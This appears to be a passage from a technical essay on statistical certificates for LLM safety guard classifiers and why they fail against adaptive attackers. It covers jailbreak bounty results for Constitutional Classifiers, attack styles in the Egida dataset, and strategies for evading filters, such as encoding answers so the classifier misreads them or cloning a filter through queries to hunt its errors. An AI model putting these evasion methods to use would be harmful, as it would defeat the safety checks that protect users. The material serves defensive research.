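To shorten the description further, Lamb and colleagues round each number to $-s$, 0 or $s$, where $s$ is a scale. Each rounded number takes 2 bits, so all 32 take 64 bits. Storing a separate 16-bit scale for every layer, as is usual, would add 512 bits. Their method, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole adapter, which cuts the description from 576 bits to 80.

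If $s$ is just large enough to cover the largest of the 32 numbers, 2-bit rounding turns every number less than a third as large into zero. Across 60 adapters, rounding with this scale raised the average risk on the training sample by 0.125. Searching for a smaller $s$ reduced the increase to 0.065. With 4 bits per number, the increase was only 0.004. The 2-bit code gave better certificates on the two small datasets, where each bit adds more to the bound, while 4 bits worked better on the two large ones.

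### An 80-bit certificate, step by step

The certificate uses the same kl bound as before, with a slightly different confidence term. Lamb and colleagues write it as a minimisation over a parameter $\lambda$, but they show that the result is the same. With 95% confidence,

$$\mathrm{kl}(\mathrm{err}_S(h)\,\|\,\mathrm{err}_P(h)) \;\le\; \frac{K \ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{0.05}}{n},$$

where $K$ is the length of the description after adding a code for the length itself:

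$$K = k + \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2\lfloor \log_2(\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 1)\rfloor + 1.$$

For $k = 80$, the length code takes $6 + 4 + 1 = 11$ bits, so $K = 91$ bits, or 63.1 nats. Egida, the smallest of the four datasets, has $n = 792$ examples for training and certification. The confidence term is then 6.7 nats, and the right-hand side is $69.8/792 = 0.088$.

If the classifier makes no training errors, the left-hand side is $-\ln(1-\mathrm{err}_P(h))$, so the error rate is at most $1 - e^{-0.088}$, or 8.4%. If it gets 10% of the training examples wrong, solving the condition numerically gives a limit of 26.9%. With separate scales and a 576-bit description, these limits would be 41% and 59%, respectively.

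The actual description is a little longer than 80 bits because it also includes the random seed, one bit for whether the file was compressed, and up to 5 bits for the chosen settings. If these additions came to 16 bits, the two limits would rise to 9.7% and 28.5%.

Lamb and colleagues report a certificate of 38.2% for Llama Guard 3 8B on Egida. Most of the difference comes from the training error. A certificate of 38.2% implies a training error of 17% to 19%, depending on the number of extra bits.

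### Certificates on four datasets

The table gives the range over the five guard models. "Compressed" refers to LoRA-GT adapters after rounding.

| Dataset | Training examples | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, compressed | Certificate, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
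| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails the certificates are very tight. With 300,567 examples, an 80-bit description adds about 0.8 percentage points to a training error of 16%. More data would barely lower the certified error, since nearly all of it is error the classifier actually makes. On Egida the certificate is roughly twice the test error.

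The guard model's size makes little difference to the certificate. On Egida, Qwen3Guard's certificate is 36.7% with 0.6 billion parameters and 36.0% with 8 billion. The adapter's length matters far more, and LoRA-GT has the tightest certificate for every model and dataset.

Lamb and colleagues describe the bounds for standard LoRA as vacuous in every case, and their tables list a limit of 100% for each model. For the shortest LoRA description on BeaverTails, at about 810,000 bits, their formula would give a limit of around 93%, which is no more useful.

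Lamb and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from compression as generally slight. The compressed adapters have test errors 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than standard LoRA on BeaverTails and 3.1 to 9.2 points higher on Egida, although the Egida test set has only 196 examples. "Slight" is a fair description for some of these models, but not for the worst case, Llama Guard 3 1B on Aegis, where the test error rises from 11.8% to 28.2%.

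In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, standard LoRA had the lower test error but the worse bound, so a company that chose between the two kinds of adapter by their bounds would pick the less accurate one. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because Lamb and colleagues picked the LoRA version with the lowest test error. But the differences on BeaverTails, which has a test set of 33,396 examples, are too large for that selection to explain.

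Lamb and colleagues also certify the probabilities that the classifiers assign, which matter to a company that sets its own blocking threshold. They use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of harm and the correct label (0 or 1). Lower scores are better, and a classifier that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The certificates on BeaverTails are between 0.129 and 0.160, well below 0.25. On Egida they are between 0.307 and 0.337, so they don't show that the classifiers' probabilities are better than a constant 50%.

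### Why the backbone costs nothing

Llama Guard 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, but the certificate counts only 32 numbers and a scale. This is valid because the union bound only has to cover the classifiers that the learner could have picked after seeing the sample. The backbone is the same whichever sample is drawn, so it adds nothing to the count. Lamb and colleagues point out that such a small adapter can be enough because the backbone can already encode a great deal of general information about harmful text. The certificate therefore measures how much the learner changed the guard model, not how complicated the guard model is.

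The bound holds only if the backbone has not learned from the sample. If a guard model had memorised the 792 labels during its original training, it would make no training errors with almost any adapter, and the formula would give a limit of 8.4% however badly the model did on new inputs. Akinwande and colleagues raise the same concern about CLIP, whose training data is not public.

Lamb and colleagues describe their benchmarks as standard evaluation sets and say they are not aware that any were used to train the guard models. For Aegis and BeaverTails, however, they certify on the published training portions, which other developers might well train on. An outsider can't easily check whether a guard model was trained on them, because some training data is in-house. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that compares guard models, lists in-house data for Qwen3Guard, and the public HH-RLHF dataset plus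 in-house data for Llama Guard 3. A company can avoid this overlap by downloading a guard model first and drawing its certification sample from later traffic.

If the backbone adds nothing to the bound's complexity term, neither does using it without an adapter. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos et al., 2025), which introduced Egida, compared the unmodified Llama Guard 3 8B with human annotators on 1,000 responses. The model agreed with them 77.7% of the time on average, excluding responses they marked as uncertain, which leaves 22.3% disagreement. A fixed classifier with a 22.3% error rate on 792 examples would get a certificate of about 26%. The fine-tuned version's certificate is 38.2%, even though its test error is only 14.3%.

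The comparison is rough because Lamb and colleagues score against the majority vote, while the 77.7% is an average over individual annotators. Still, it suggests that with 792 examples, fine-tuning can improve the classifier while worsening its certificate.

### Holding out a tenth of the data

Lamb and colleagues compared their certificates with ordinary held-out tests of different sizes. Their certificates were tighter when the held-out set was very small, by up to 27 points on Egida. The held-out test gave the tighter bound once they held out about 10% of the examples on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, or 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other.

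With a held-out test, a company also doesn't need to compress its adapter to get a bound. Suppose it trains a standard LoRA adapter on 713 of the 792 Egida examples and tests it on the other 79. If the adapter gets 10% of those 79 wrong, in line with the LoRA test errors in the table, the kl bound limits its error rate to about 20%. The compressed adapters trained on all 792 examples have certified error bounds of 36% or more, and they make more mistakes than standard ones.

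The held-out test therefore looks like the better choice for a company that just wants the lowest certified error rate, even on the smallest of these datasets. The evidence is mixed for Lamb and colleagues' other argument, that their certificates help to explain which classifiers generalise well. In one experiment with Llama Guard 3 1B, they chose among LoRA-GT settings either by the certificate or by the error on a held-out tenth of the data. Averaged over the four datasets, the test errors were similar, at 21.7% when choosing by certificate and 20.9% when choosing by held-out error. On Egida, they were 20.4% and 16.8%.

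### Certified on jailbreaks

Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, but what its certificates cover depends on how the dataset was built, so they are not necessarily guarantees against people who write jailbreaks. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets. They rewrote each one in about 20 attack styles, such as phrasing the request in the past tense or as a technical report, which gave 61,830 prompts including the originals. They then drew 1,000 prompts at random, collected responses from ten open-weight chatbots, and had three annotators label each response. Lamb and colleagues split the 1,000 labelled responses at random and, after dropping a few very long ones, trained and certified on 792.

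A draw from $P$ is therefore a random choice from a fixed pool of requests, attack styles and chatbots. Lamb and colleagues state that the certificate covers only future draws from this distribution. For example, it applies to the mixture of ten chatbots as a whole, but not to any single chatbot.

The same goes for attack styles. Each request appears in about 21 versions, so each version makes up roughly 5% of the pool. A limit of 36% would still hold if the classifier were wrong about every response to seven of those versions and right about all the others, because its error rate on random draws from the pool would be 33%. An attacker who identified those seven versions could use them every time.

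The random split also means that the same attack styles appear in training and in testing. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, they instead put some attack styles only in the training set and others only in the test set, to see whether the chatbots would cope with unfamiliar attacks. Such a test is more informative about new jailbreaks, but it breaks the certificate's assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expect new jailbreaks to keep appearing, since finding one takes only access to a model and some imagination.

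The attacks in Egida also target chatbots rather than safety classifiers. They were designed to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, and the classifier only receives the result. Nobody adjusted the prompts or responses to get past Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. An attacker who knows that a classifier is checking the answers can ask the chatbot to write them in a form that the classifier's backbone processes incorrectly. The pool contains no examples of anyone trying this against the classifier that Lamb and colleagues certified.

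## What fails when an attacker chooses the inputs, and by how much?

A certificate stays true when attackers choose the inputs, but it no longer limits how often the filter will be wrong. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that the filter $h$ mislabels. A certificate of 1% means that a random draw from $P$ lands in $E$ at most 1% of the time. If the attacker's next input has distribution $Q$, it lands in $E$ with probability $Q(E)$. An attacker who knows one input in $E$ can submit it, which makes $Q(E)$ equal to 1.

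Line (2) in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality is false if $p$ is the error rate under $Q$ and the labelled prompts come from $P$. Markov's inequality, the union bound and Kraft's inequality still hold.

More data from $P$ doesn't fix this. With an unlimited sample, the company would know $P(E)$ exactly, but $Q(E)$ could still be 1. Even a filter with zero error under $P$ can be wrong about texts that never occur under $P$.

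*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that realisability doesn't help either. Even if some hypothesis in $H$ labels every input correctly, the learner has only the sample to find it with. An attacker can concentrate on inputs that the learner's chosen hypothesis gets wrong, or choose inputs so far from the training examples that those examples no longer determine the correct label.

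### How far can the error rate rise?

Two inequalities connect the error rates under $P$ and $Q$. For the first, suppose that no input is more than $\Lambda$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. Then

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) = \sum_{x \in E} Q(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in E} \Lambda\, P(x) = \Lambda \cdot \mathrm{err}_P(h).$$

The second uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of inputs. Since $E$ is one such set,

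$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(h) + |P - Q|_{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

Goldwasser and colleagues state this inequality for the share of inputs that a classifier declines to label, and the same argument works for errors.

The inequalities suit different kinds of change. Suppose the filter has an error rate of 1%, and attackers then start sending 2% of the traffic, using only prompts that previously had probability zero, so no finite $\Lambda$ exists. The total variation distance is still only 0.02, so the overall error rate is at most 3%. That rate is low for the traffic as a whole, but it is possible even if the filter misses every attack prompt.

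Neither inequality can be improved without more information about $Q$. An attacker with a limit on $\Lambda$ can make each of the filter's errors $\Lambda$ times as likely, until their total probability reaches 1. An attacker with a limit on total variation distance can move that much probability from inputs the filter labels correctly to inputs it gets wrong.

### Harmful prompts only

In the mildest case, attackers need no skill and send prompts that look just like the harmful ones already in the company's traffic. $Q$ is then $P$ restricted to harmful prompts. If 0.5% of the traffic is harmful, each of these prompts is 200 times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, so $\Lambda = 200$, and a certificate of 1% gives a useless limit of 200%. Even a filter that passes everything would meet the certificate, since it is wrong on only 0.5% of the traffic.

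To limit the miss rate to 10%, the company would need a certificate of 0.05%. At 95% confidence with no observed errors, this takes about 6,000 random prompts for a filter fixed in advance and about 283,000 for a 200-bit rule set. A guarantee over harmful prompts alone takes only 29 harmful prompts without a miss for the fixed filter, but the company would have to label about 5,800 random prompts to find that many. If it asked its staff to write them instead, they would come from a different distribution.

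### Many tries

Now suppose the company does have a guarantee over harmful prompts, and the miss rate is 1%. An attacker who makes $t$ independent tries gets at least one prompt through with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{\,t}.$$

This is 50% after 69 tries and 99% after 459. The guarantee holds for every single try, but the attacker needs only one success.

An attacker has an even chance of getting a harmful prompt past the classifier after about $0.69/m$ tries, where $m$ is the miss rate, so halving the miss rate doubles the number of tries needed. To certify a miss rate of $m$ with 95% confidence, the company needs about $3/m$ labelled harmful prompts, and the classifier must catch all of them. If the true miss rate is close to the certified one, the attacker therefore needs fewer than a quarter as many tries as the company needed labels.

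Suspending accounts slows an attacker down. If the company suspends each account after ten blocked prompts, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding with any one account before losing it, and about even odds of at least one success with seven accounts.

Compounding can also work against the attacker if the harmful project needs many separate answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a simple model in which a would-be weapon maker needs help with $N$ steps in a row and has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%. They call the model illustrative and note that it treats the steps as independent. That assumption fails if one jailbreak works for every step, so they concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all harmful questions in a field.

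Real tries aren't independent either. Ten variants of one blocked prompt will often all fail, so they give an attacker a lower chance of success than ten unrelated prompts would. But an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 69 tries.

### One known error, submitted again and again

Once an attacker finds a prompt $x$ that gets through, they can put all of $Q$'s probability on $x$, which makes the error rate under $Q$ 100% regardless of the certificate. The ratio $\Lambda$ is then $1/P(x)$, so if $x$ has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in ordinary traffic, $\Lambda$ is a billion.

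Goldwasser and colleagues simulated such an attacker with handwritten letters. They trained a classifier, found test letters that it got wrong, and repeated those letters many times in the test set. They argue that any method that decides in advance which inputs to decline will fail here, however cautious it is, as long as the attacker can find one misclassified input that it doesn't decline. They propose deciding what to decline after looking at the incoming inputs, where a suspicious cluster will show up.

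A company can add $x$ to a list of blocked prompts as soon as someone reports it, but the attacker can then change a few words. A guarantee that covers such changes would have to bound the robust error. Also, only one person has to find $x$, since anyone who reads about it can use it.

### What feedback does to a guarantee

An attacker normally learns whether each prompt got through, which gives at least one bit of feedback per try, and $k$ bits can lead to $2^k$ different next prompts. The calculation for independent tries does not account for this feedback. How quickly a search succeeds depends on where the classifier's errors lie and how they are connected, and the error rate under $P$ does not show either.

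The company's own test set also becomes less reliable when its results influence which classifiers are tested next. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) shows that if $m$ classifiers are chosen in advance, the number of test examples needs to grow only with the logarithm of $m$. If each choice may depend on earlier results and the tester reports plain averages, the number may have to grow in proportion to $m$, even with a single round of adaptation.

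In an extreme example, a company has a test set of 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and 1,000 worthless filters that label each prompt by tossing a coin. The company learns one bit about each filter, whether it got more than half of the test set right. It reverses the labels of those that didn't, then combines all 1,000 filters by majority vote. Each filter now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined filter gets about 60% of the test set right but only 50% of new prompts. This gap is about 10 points, whereas 1,000 filters chosen in advance would have had a gap of at most 2.2 points with 95% confidence.

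Companies that tune a filter against a test set produce a weaker form of the same effect without intending to. As evidence, Dwork and colleagues cite Kaggle's data-science competitions, where entrants see their scores on one test set many times and the organisers then rescore the best entries on a fresh one. The comparison often shows significant overfitting to the reused set.

The description length of the feedback limits the damage. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that if the feedback so far fits into $k$ bits, it can take at most $2^k$ values. Each value leads to one next filter, so a union bound over all of them multiplies the failure probability by at most $2^k$. This is the Occam bound again, with the length of the feedback in place of the length of the rule set.

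Suppose the company patches its filter after every reported jailbreak and retests it on the same 10,000 held-out prompts. If each test returns a score with 256 possible values, 30 tests reveal 240 bits, and the gap for the next filter rises from 1.2 points to 9.2. If each test returns only "pass" or "fail", 30 tests reveal 30 bits, and the gap is 3.4 points. If the company also commits to replacing the test set after two failures, there are only 466 possible sequences of results, and the gap is 2.1 points. One of the two methods that Dwork and colleagues propose for reusing a test set relies on limiting failures in this way. The other adds random noise to its answers and gives a detailed one only when the training and test results disagree.

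These methods protect the company's estimate of the error rate under $P$ by limiting how much information about the test set is revealed. They don't protect against an attacker who changes the input distribution to $Q$. Such an attacker doesn't need information about the test set, and one who can download the filter can run it on any number of inputs and see its exact outputs.

### Budgeting for a shift

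If $Q$ can't be equal to $P$, a company might at least assume that it is close. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) developed the best-known bound of this kind in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. For every $h$ in $H$,

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;\le\; \mathrm{err}_P(h) + D(P,Q) + \lambda^*.$$

Here $D(P,Q)$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of hypotheses in $H$, between how often the pair disagrees under $P$ and how often it disagrees under $Q$. The term $\lambda^*$ is the smallest value of $\mathrm{err}_P(g) + \mathrm{err}_Q(g)$ over all $g$ in $H$. The proof has three steps. Under $Q$, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $g$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Moving from $Q$ to $P$ changes that disagreement rate by at most $D(P,Q)$. Under $P$, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates.

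$D$ is never larger than the total variation distance, because it measures the difference between the distributions only on sets where two hypotheses disagree. The company can estimate $D$ from unlabelled prompts if $H$ is small enough. But the company can't estimate $\lambda^*$ without labels from $Q$, so it has to assume that some hypothesis does well on both distributions.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, take a different approach. Their certificate covers every distribution within a chosen distance $\rho$ of $P$, and they need to know nothing about the classifier except its verdicts. They measure distance by

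$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{1 - \textstyle\sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}},$$

the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no inputs in common. For a filter with error rate $e$ under $P$, their theorem simplifies to

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h) \le e + 2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\,\sqrt{e(1-e)} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2e),$$

and applies as long as $\rho^2 \le 1 - \sqrt{e}$. The table gives the limits for a filter with an error rate of 1%.

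| Hellinger distance allowed | Limit on the error rate under $Q$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.949 (the largest the theorem covers) | 100% |

If attackers come to make up 2% of traffic, the shift corresponds to a distance of 0.1, so a budget of that size is realistic for changes in overall traffic. Weber and colleagues computed such certificates for large image and language classifiers, and report the first non-vacuous ones for ImageNet. Their examples of shift include a self-driving car that meets desert conditions after training in the north. Nobody chooses those conditions to make the car fail, so it is reasonable to assume that the shift is moderate and to check the assumption afterwards.

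An attacker has no reason to stay within the budget, and the three cases above exceed it. If harmful prompts are 0.5% of the traffic, sending only harmful prompts puts $Q$ at a distance of 0.964 from $P$, which is outside the theorem's range for this filter. Repeating one rare prompt raises the distance to almost exactly 1.

A larger budget would not solve the problem either. The best distribution for an attacker is $P$ restricted to the filter's errors. Its squared distance from $P$ is $1 - \sqrt{e}$, which is exactly where the limit reaches 100%. The same holds for any measure of distance, because if a set of distributions includes one that falls entirely on the filter's errors, any correct limit for that set is 100%. Every useful certificate of this kind therefore leaves out the attacks that matter most, and the company can only hope that something else rules them out.

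### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but Young wrote 145 for the study, many of them phrased like ordinary business or research requests. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy on the new prompts was 33.8%.

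The study reports that this model's accuracy was 57.2 percentage points lower on the new prompts than on the 1,300 public ones, where it was 91.0%. Accuracy on the new prompts was 51.5 points below the overall figure.

Almost all of the new prompts were harmful, while about 500 of the public ones were harmless conversations, so the two figures mix misses and false alarms in different proportions. This turns out not to matter much. The model labelled 82.0% of all harmful prompts correctly. From the totals, it must have caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones. (The study's counts by source add up to 1,545, so these figures are approximate.)

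By the total variation inequality, a rise of 57 points in the error rate would require a total variation distance of at least 0.57 between the two sources of prompts. Another possible explanation is that guard models may have trained on the public prompts, in which case the 91.0% partly measures performance on training data. Young raises this possibility but says the data can't confirm it.

Some of the drop may also come from the labels. The study's new prompts include "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which many policies would allow. Young reports that annotators agreed closely on the new prompts, but a guard model trained under a different policy could reasonably label them differently from all the annotators.

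The results don't support Young's recommendation to judge guard models by how small the gap is between their accuracy on public and new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points, but its accuracy was only 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones. It also blocked about a third of harmless prompts. Only LlamaGuard-3-1B was more accurate on the new prompts, at 51.0%, and it blocked a similar share of harmless ones. A model that flags many prompts of every kind will catch more unfamiliar attacks, and a model that flagged prompts at random would have hardly any gap.

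The test is also milder than a real attack. Every model received the same prompts, one at a time, and nobody revised a prompt after seeing a verdict. The test measures a shift to a different fixed distribution, so a determined attacker should do better.

### Thousands of hours of attack

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers against people who revised their prompts. These classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples, which language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first test, Sharma and colleagues protected a Claude model with a prototype. They gave outsiders ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from about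 3,200 to 7,400.

No attacker succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nine of the 113 submitted reports answered more than six questions at that standard. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. With this version, 4.4% of automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded, down from 86% without the classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The thousands of hours of testing were therefore done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

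In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 participants tried to jailbreak a classifier-guarded system focused on chemical weapons. They spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. No one got the system to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one. Anthropic notes that the test was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, and because the classifiers stayed the same all week. Participants could therefore keep searching for errors in one fixed $h$.

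Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). They found that attackers could exploit the old design because it judged prompts and answers separately, so the new design judges each answer together with its prompt. In its final form, a classifier that uses very little compute checks all exchanges by reading the chatbot's internal activations, and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger guard model for a second check.

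The old design and three new ones were tested with eight questions. A "high-risk" breach is an attack that gets answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table also includes the two earlier tests.

| System | Attack effort | Breaches | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | about 4,700 hours | none universal | about 44% |
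| Public demonstration | about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 exchanges | 1 universal, 1 borderline | not reported |
| Old design, retested | 695,000 attempts | 13 high-risk, 4 of them universal | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer judged together | 226,000 attempts | 2 high-risk, 1 of them universal | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 attempts | 5 high-risk, none universal | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 attempts, about 1,700 hours | 1 high-risk, not universal | 0.050% |

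Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% and describes it as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that figure is a 0.38-percentage-point increase measured in 2025 on 5,000 conversations, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. The drop is about a third if the baseline is instead the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues give for the old design.

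The evidence suggests that the final version is harder to breach, but the numbers are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk breaches on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This comparison is rough because the attempts weren't independent, and the bounty rules and questions changed between tests. The absence of universal jailbreaks in a bounty programme is also limited evidence that none exist. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

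The final version's breach rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts measures how much searching it took to find an attack, unlike the miss rate in the calculation for independent tries. The person who found the attack needed about 30 hours, and could then have reused it on the next attempt.

Attackers still need a useful answer, a constraint unrelated to the distance between distributions. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that had worked on the old design on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Having to disguise everything therefore leaves an attacker with less accurate answers. But the difference between the two attacks worries the researchers, because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

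Tests like these could support a certificate if they sampled attackers, rather than prompts, at random. If the 183 active participants in the first test had been a random sample of potential attackers, their failure would show with 95% confidence that at most 1.6% of such attackers could find a universal jailbreak for the prototype with similar time and rewards. But Anthropic selected the participants from applicants, so they weren't a random sample. Even a rate of 1.6% would allow 160 of 10,000 attackers to succeed, and any of them could publish the jailbreak.

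## Does simplicity itself protect against chosen inputs?

Attackers can't fool a filter that labels every possible input correctly. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, call the search for such a rule exact learning, a term they take from Angluin's work of 1988. They point out that it amounts to doing well under every distribution at once:

$$\max_{Q}\, \mathrm{err}_Q(h) \;=\; \max_{x}\, \mathbf{1}[\,h(x) \neq y(x)\,].$$

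The right-hand side is 1 if $h$ makes any error, because an attacker can put all of $Q$ on that error, and 0 otherwise. Preferring simple rules might help a learner reach zero, since it leaves fewer wrong rules to exclude.

### When the shortest rule is exactly right

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, study a setting where simplicity does protect against chosen inputs. Inputs are strings of 0s and 1s, and the learner sees the correct label of every string up to some length $N$. It tries candidate rules from simplest to most complex and returns the first that fits these labels. If $N$ is large enough, this is the true rule, so it labels every longer string correctly too.

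To prove this, suppose the true rule has complexity $c$. The learner stops at the true rule at the latest, so it can only go wrong by stopping at a wrong rule that is no more complex. Finitely many rules have complexity up to $c$, and any two different ones disagree on some string, so we can choose $N$ such that each pair disagrees on a string of length at most $N$. The sample then rules out every wrong rule of complexity up to $c$. The proof doesn't use a distribution, so the result holds no matter who chooses the longer strings.

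The length required depends on the class. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. If the true rule is an automaton with $c$ states, strings of length up to $2c-2$ are enough. For ten states, that means labelling all 524,287 binary strings of up to 18 bits. For context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matched brackets, no computable formula gives a sufficient length. If one existed, a computer could decide whether any two grammars are equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length, but no algorithm can decide this.

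A similar argument works for random prompts. With 95% confidence, every 200-bit rule set that makes no errors on 10,000 prompts has an error rate of at most 1.4%. Suppose the true rule set takes 200 bits and every other rule set of that length or less disagrees with it on more than 1.4% of traffic. Then, with the same confidence, only the true rule set fits the sample, so the bound on average error guarantees that a rule set of that length which fits the sample is correct on every input.

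Preferring short rules also helps against some rivals that differ from the true rule less often. One rival might be the true rule plus an exception for prompts in an obscure cipher. If one prompt in a million uses the cipher, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. The exception takes extra bits, though, so a learner that picks the shortest rule will not add it. Rivals at least as short as the true rule are still dangerous. For example, if the company's real policy contains a rare exception, the shortest rule that fits the sample may leave it out.

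### Do harmful-content labels meet the conditions?

The result of Chen and colleagues holds only if a true rule exists within the class, the labels contain no errors, and the sample excludes every rival rule. The learner also needs unlimited computing time to find the simplest rule that fits. Harmful-content labels don't meet most of these conditions.

A filter that blocks any text containing one particular 80-bit string, the length of a ten-letter word, needs 81 states. For a filter of that size, the theorem requires a sample containing every string of up to 160 bits, which is about $3 \times 10^{48}$ strings. A much smaller set of well-chosen strings would be enough, but the company would have to know which ones to choose.

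The company also can't tell when it has seen enough labelled prompts unless it knows an upper limit on the complexity of the true rule. For any sample, some more complex rule fits every label but differs from the true rule on one longer prompt. Without a known limit, the company therefore can't rule out further exceptions to a policy, however many labelled prompts it collects.

The labels are a deeper problem. György and colleagues recommend exact learning for deductive reasoning, where rules determine the right answer. They consider it impossible in general when only data define the task, as in image recognition. Harmfulness is closer to image recognition, because annotators settle the hard cases and often disagree. A policy may have exact parts, such as a ban on listed web addresses, but a programmer can write those checks directly.

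When several rules fit the sample, a preference for short rules can select the wrong one. Yang and colleagues prove this for models that learn from step-by-step solutions to nested problems. In the training data, the answer to an inner problem may equal the final answer, and copying it can be a shorter rule than working it out. A model can then be perfect on new solutions from the same distribution and still fail when it gets the subproblem alone. Their remedy is to hide the surrounding text, which makes copying impossible.

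Detectors of malicious prompts can take similar shortcuts. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examines probes, which are classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In one set of results, probes were at least 99.3% accurate on four collections of malicious prompts, but 18% to 37% accurate on versions that controlled for superficial patterns. The probes had mostly learned the phrasing of instructions and certain trigger words.

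The conditions hold much better for an attacker who wants to copy the filter. Suppose the filter is a 200-bit rule set on a public backbone, and the attacker knows the code for writing rules but not the rules themselves. The attacker submits 10,000 ordinary prompts and records the verdicts, which are noise-free labels from a rule that is certainly in the class. With 95% confidence, any rule set of at most 200 bits that reproduces every verdict will agree with the filter on at least 98.6% of similar prompts. The attacker can then look for errors in the copy without alerting the company. For a longer rule set, the same guarantee would take more queries.

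### Accurate short rules can be fragile

A short rule can be accurate on ordinary inputs yet easy to defeat with small changes to those inputs. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves this with two artificial examples. In both, an input is a list of numbers, and the attacker may change each number by up to $\varepsilon$.

In one example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each of the $n$ numbers equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. A simple classifier adds up the numbers and returns the sign of the total. With 40,000 numbers, the total is 800 in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of 200, so the classifier is wrong about once in 30,000 inputs. (Nakkiran's text gives the average as $0.01n$, but $0.51 - 0.49$ is 0.02. The argument works either way.)

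An attacker who moves every number by 0.03 in the wrong direction shifts the total by 1,200 and flips the verdict on about 98% of inputs. Random changes do almost nothing, even at 0.5 per number, because they mostly cancel out. A test with random noise would therefore make the classifier look safe.

Every linear classifier, meaning one that compares a weighted sum with zero, is vulnerable here. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, Nakkiran's proof implies a robust error of at least 11%. A classifier that reads a single number can't be fooled by changes of 0.5, but it is wrong 49% of the time. Rounding each number to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding solves the problem completely, and the resulting classifier takes only a few more bits to describe.

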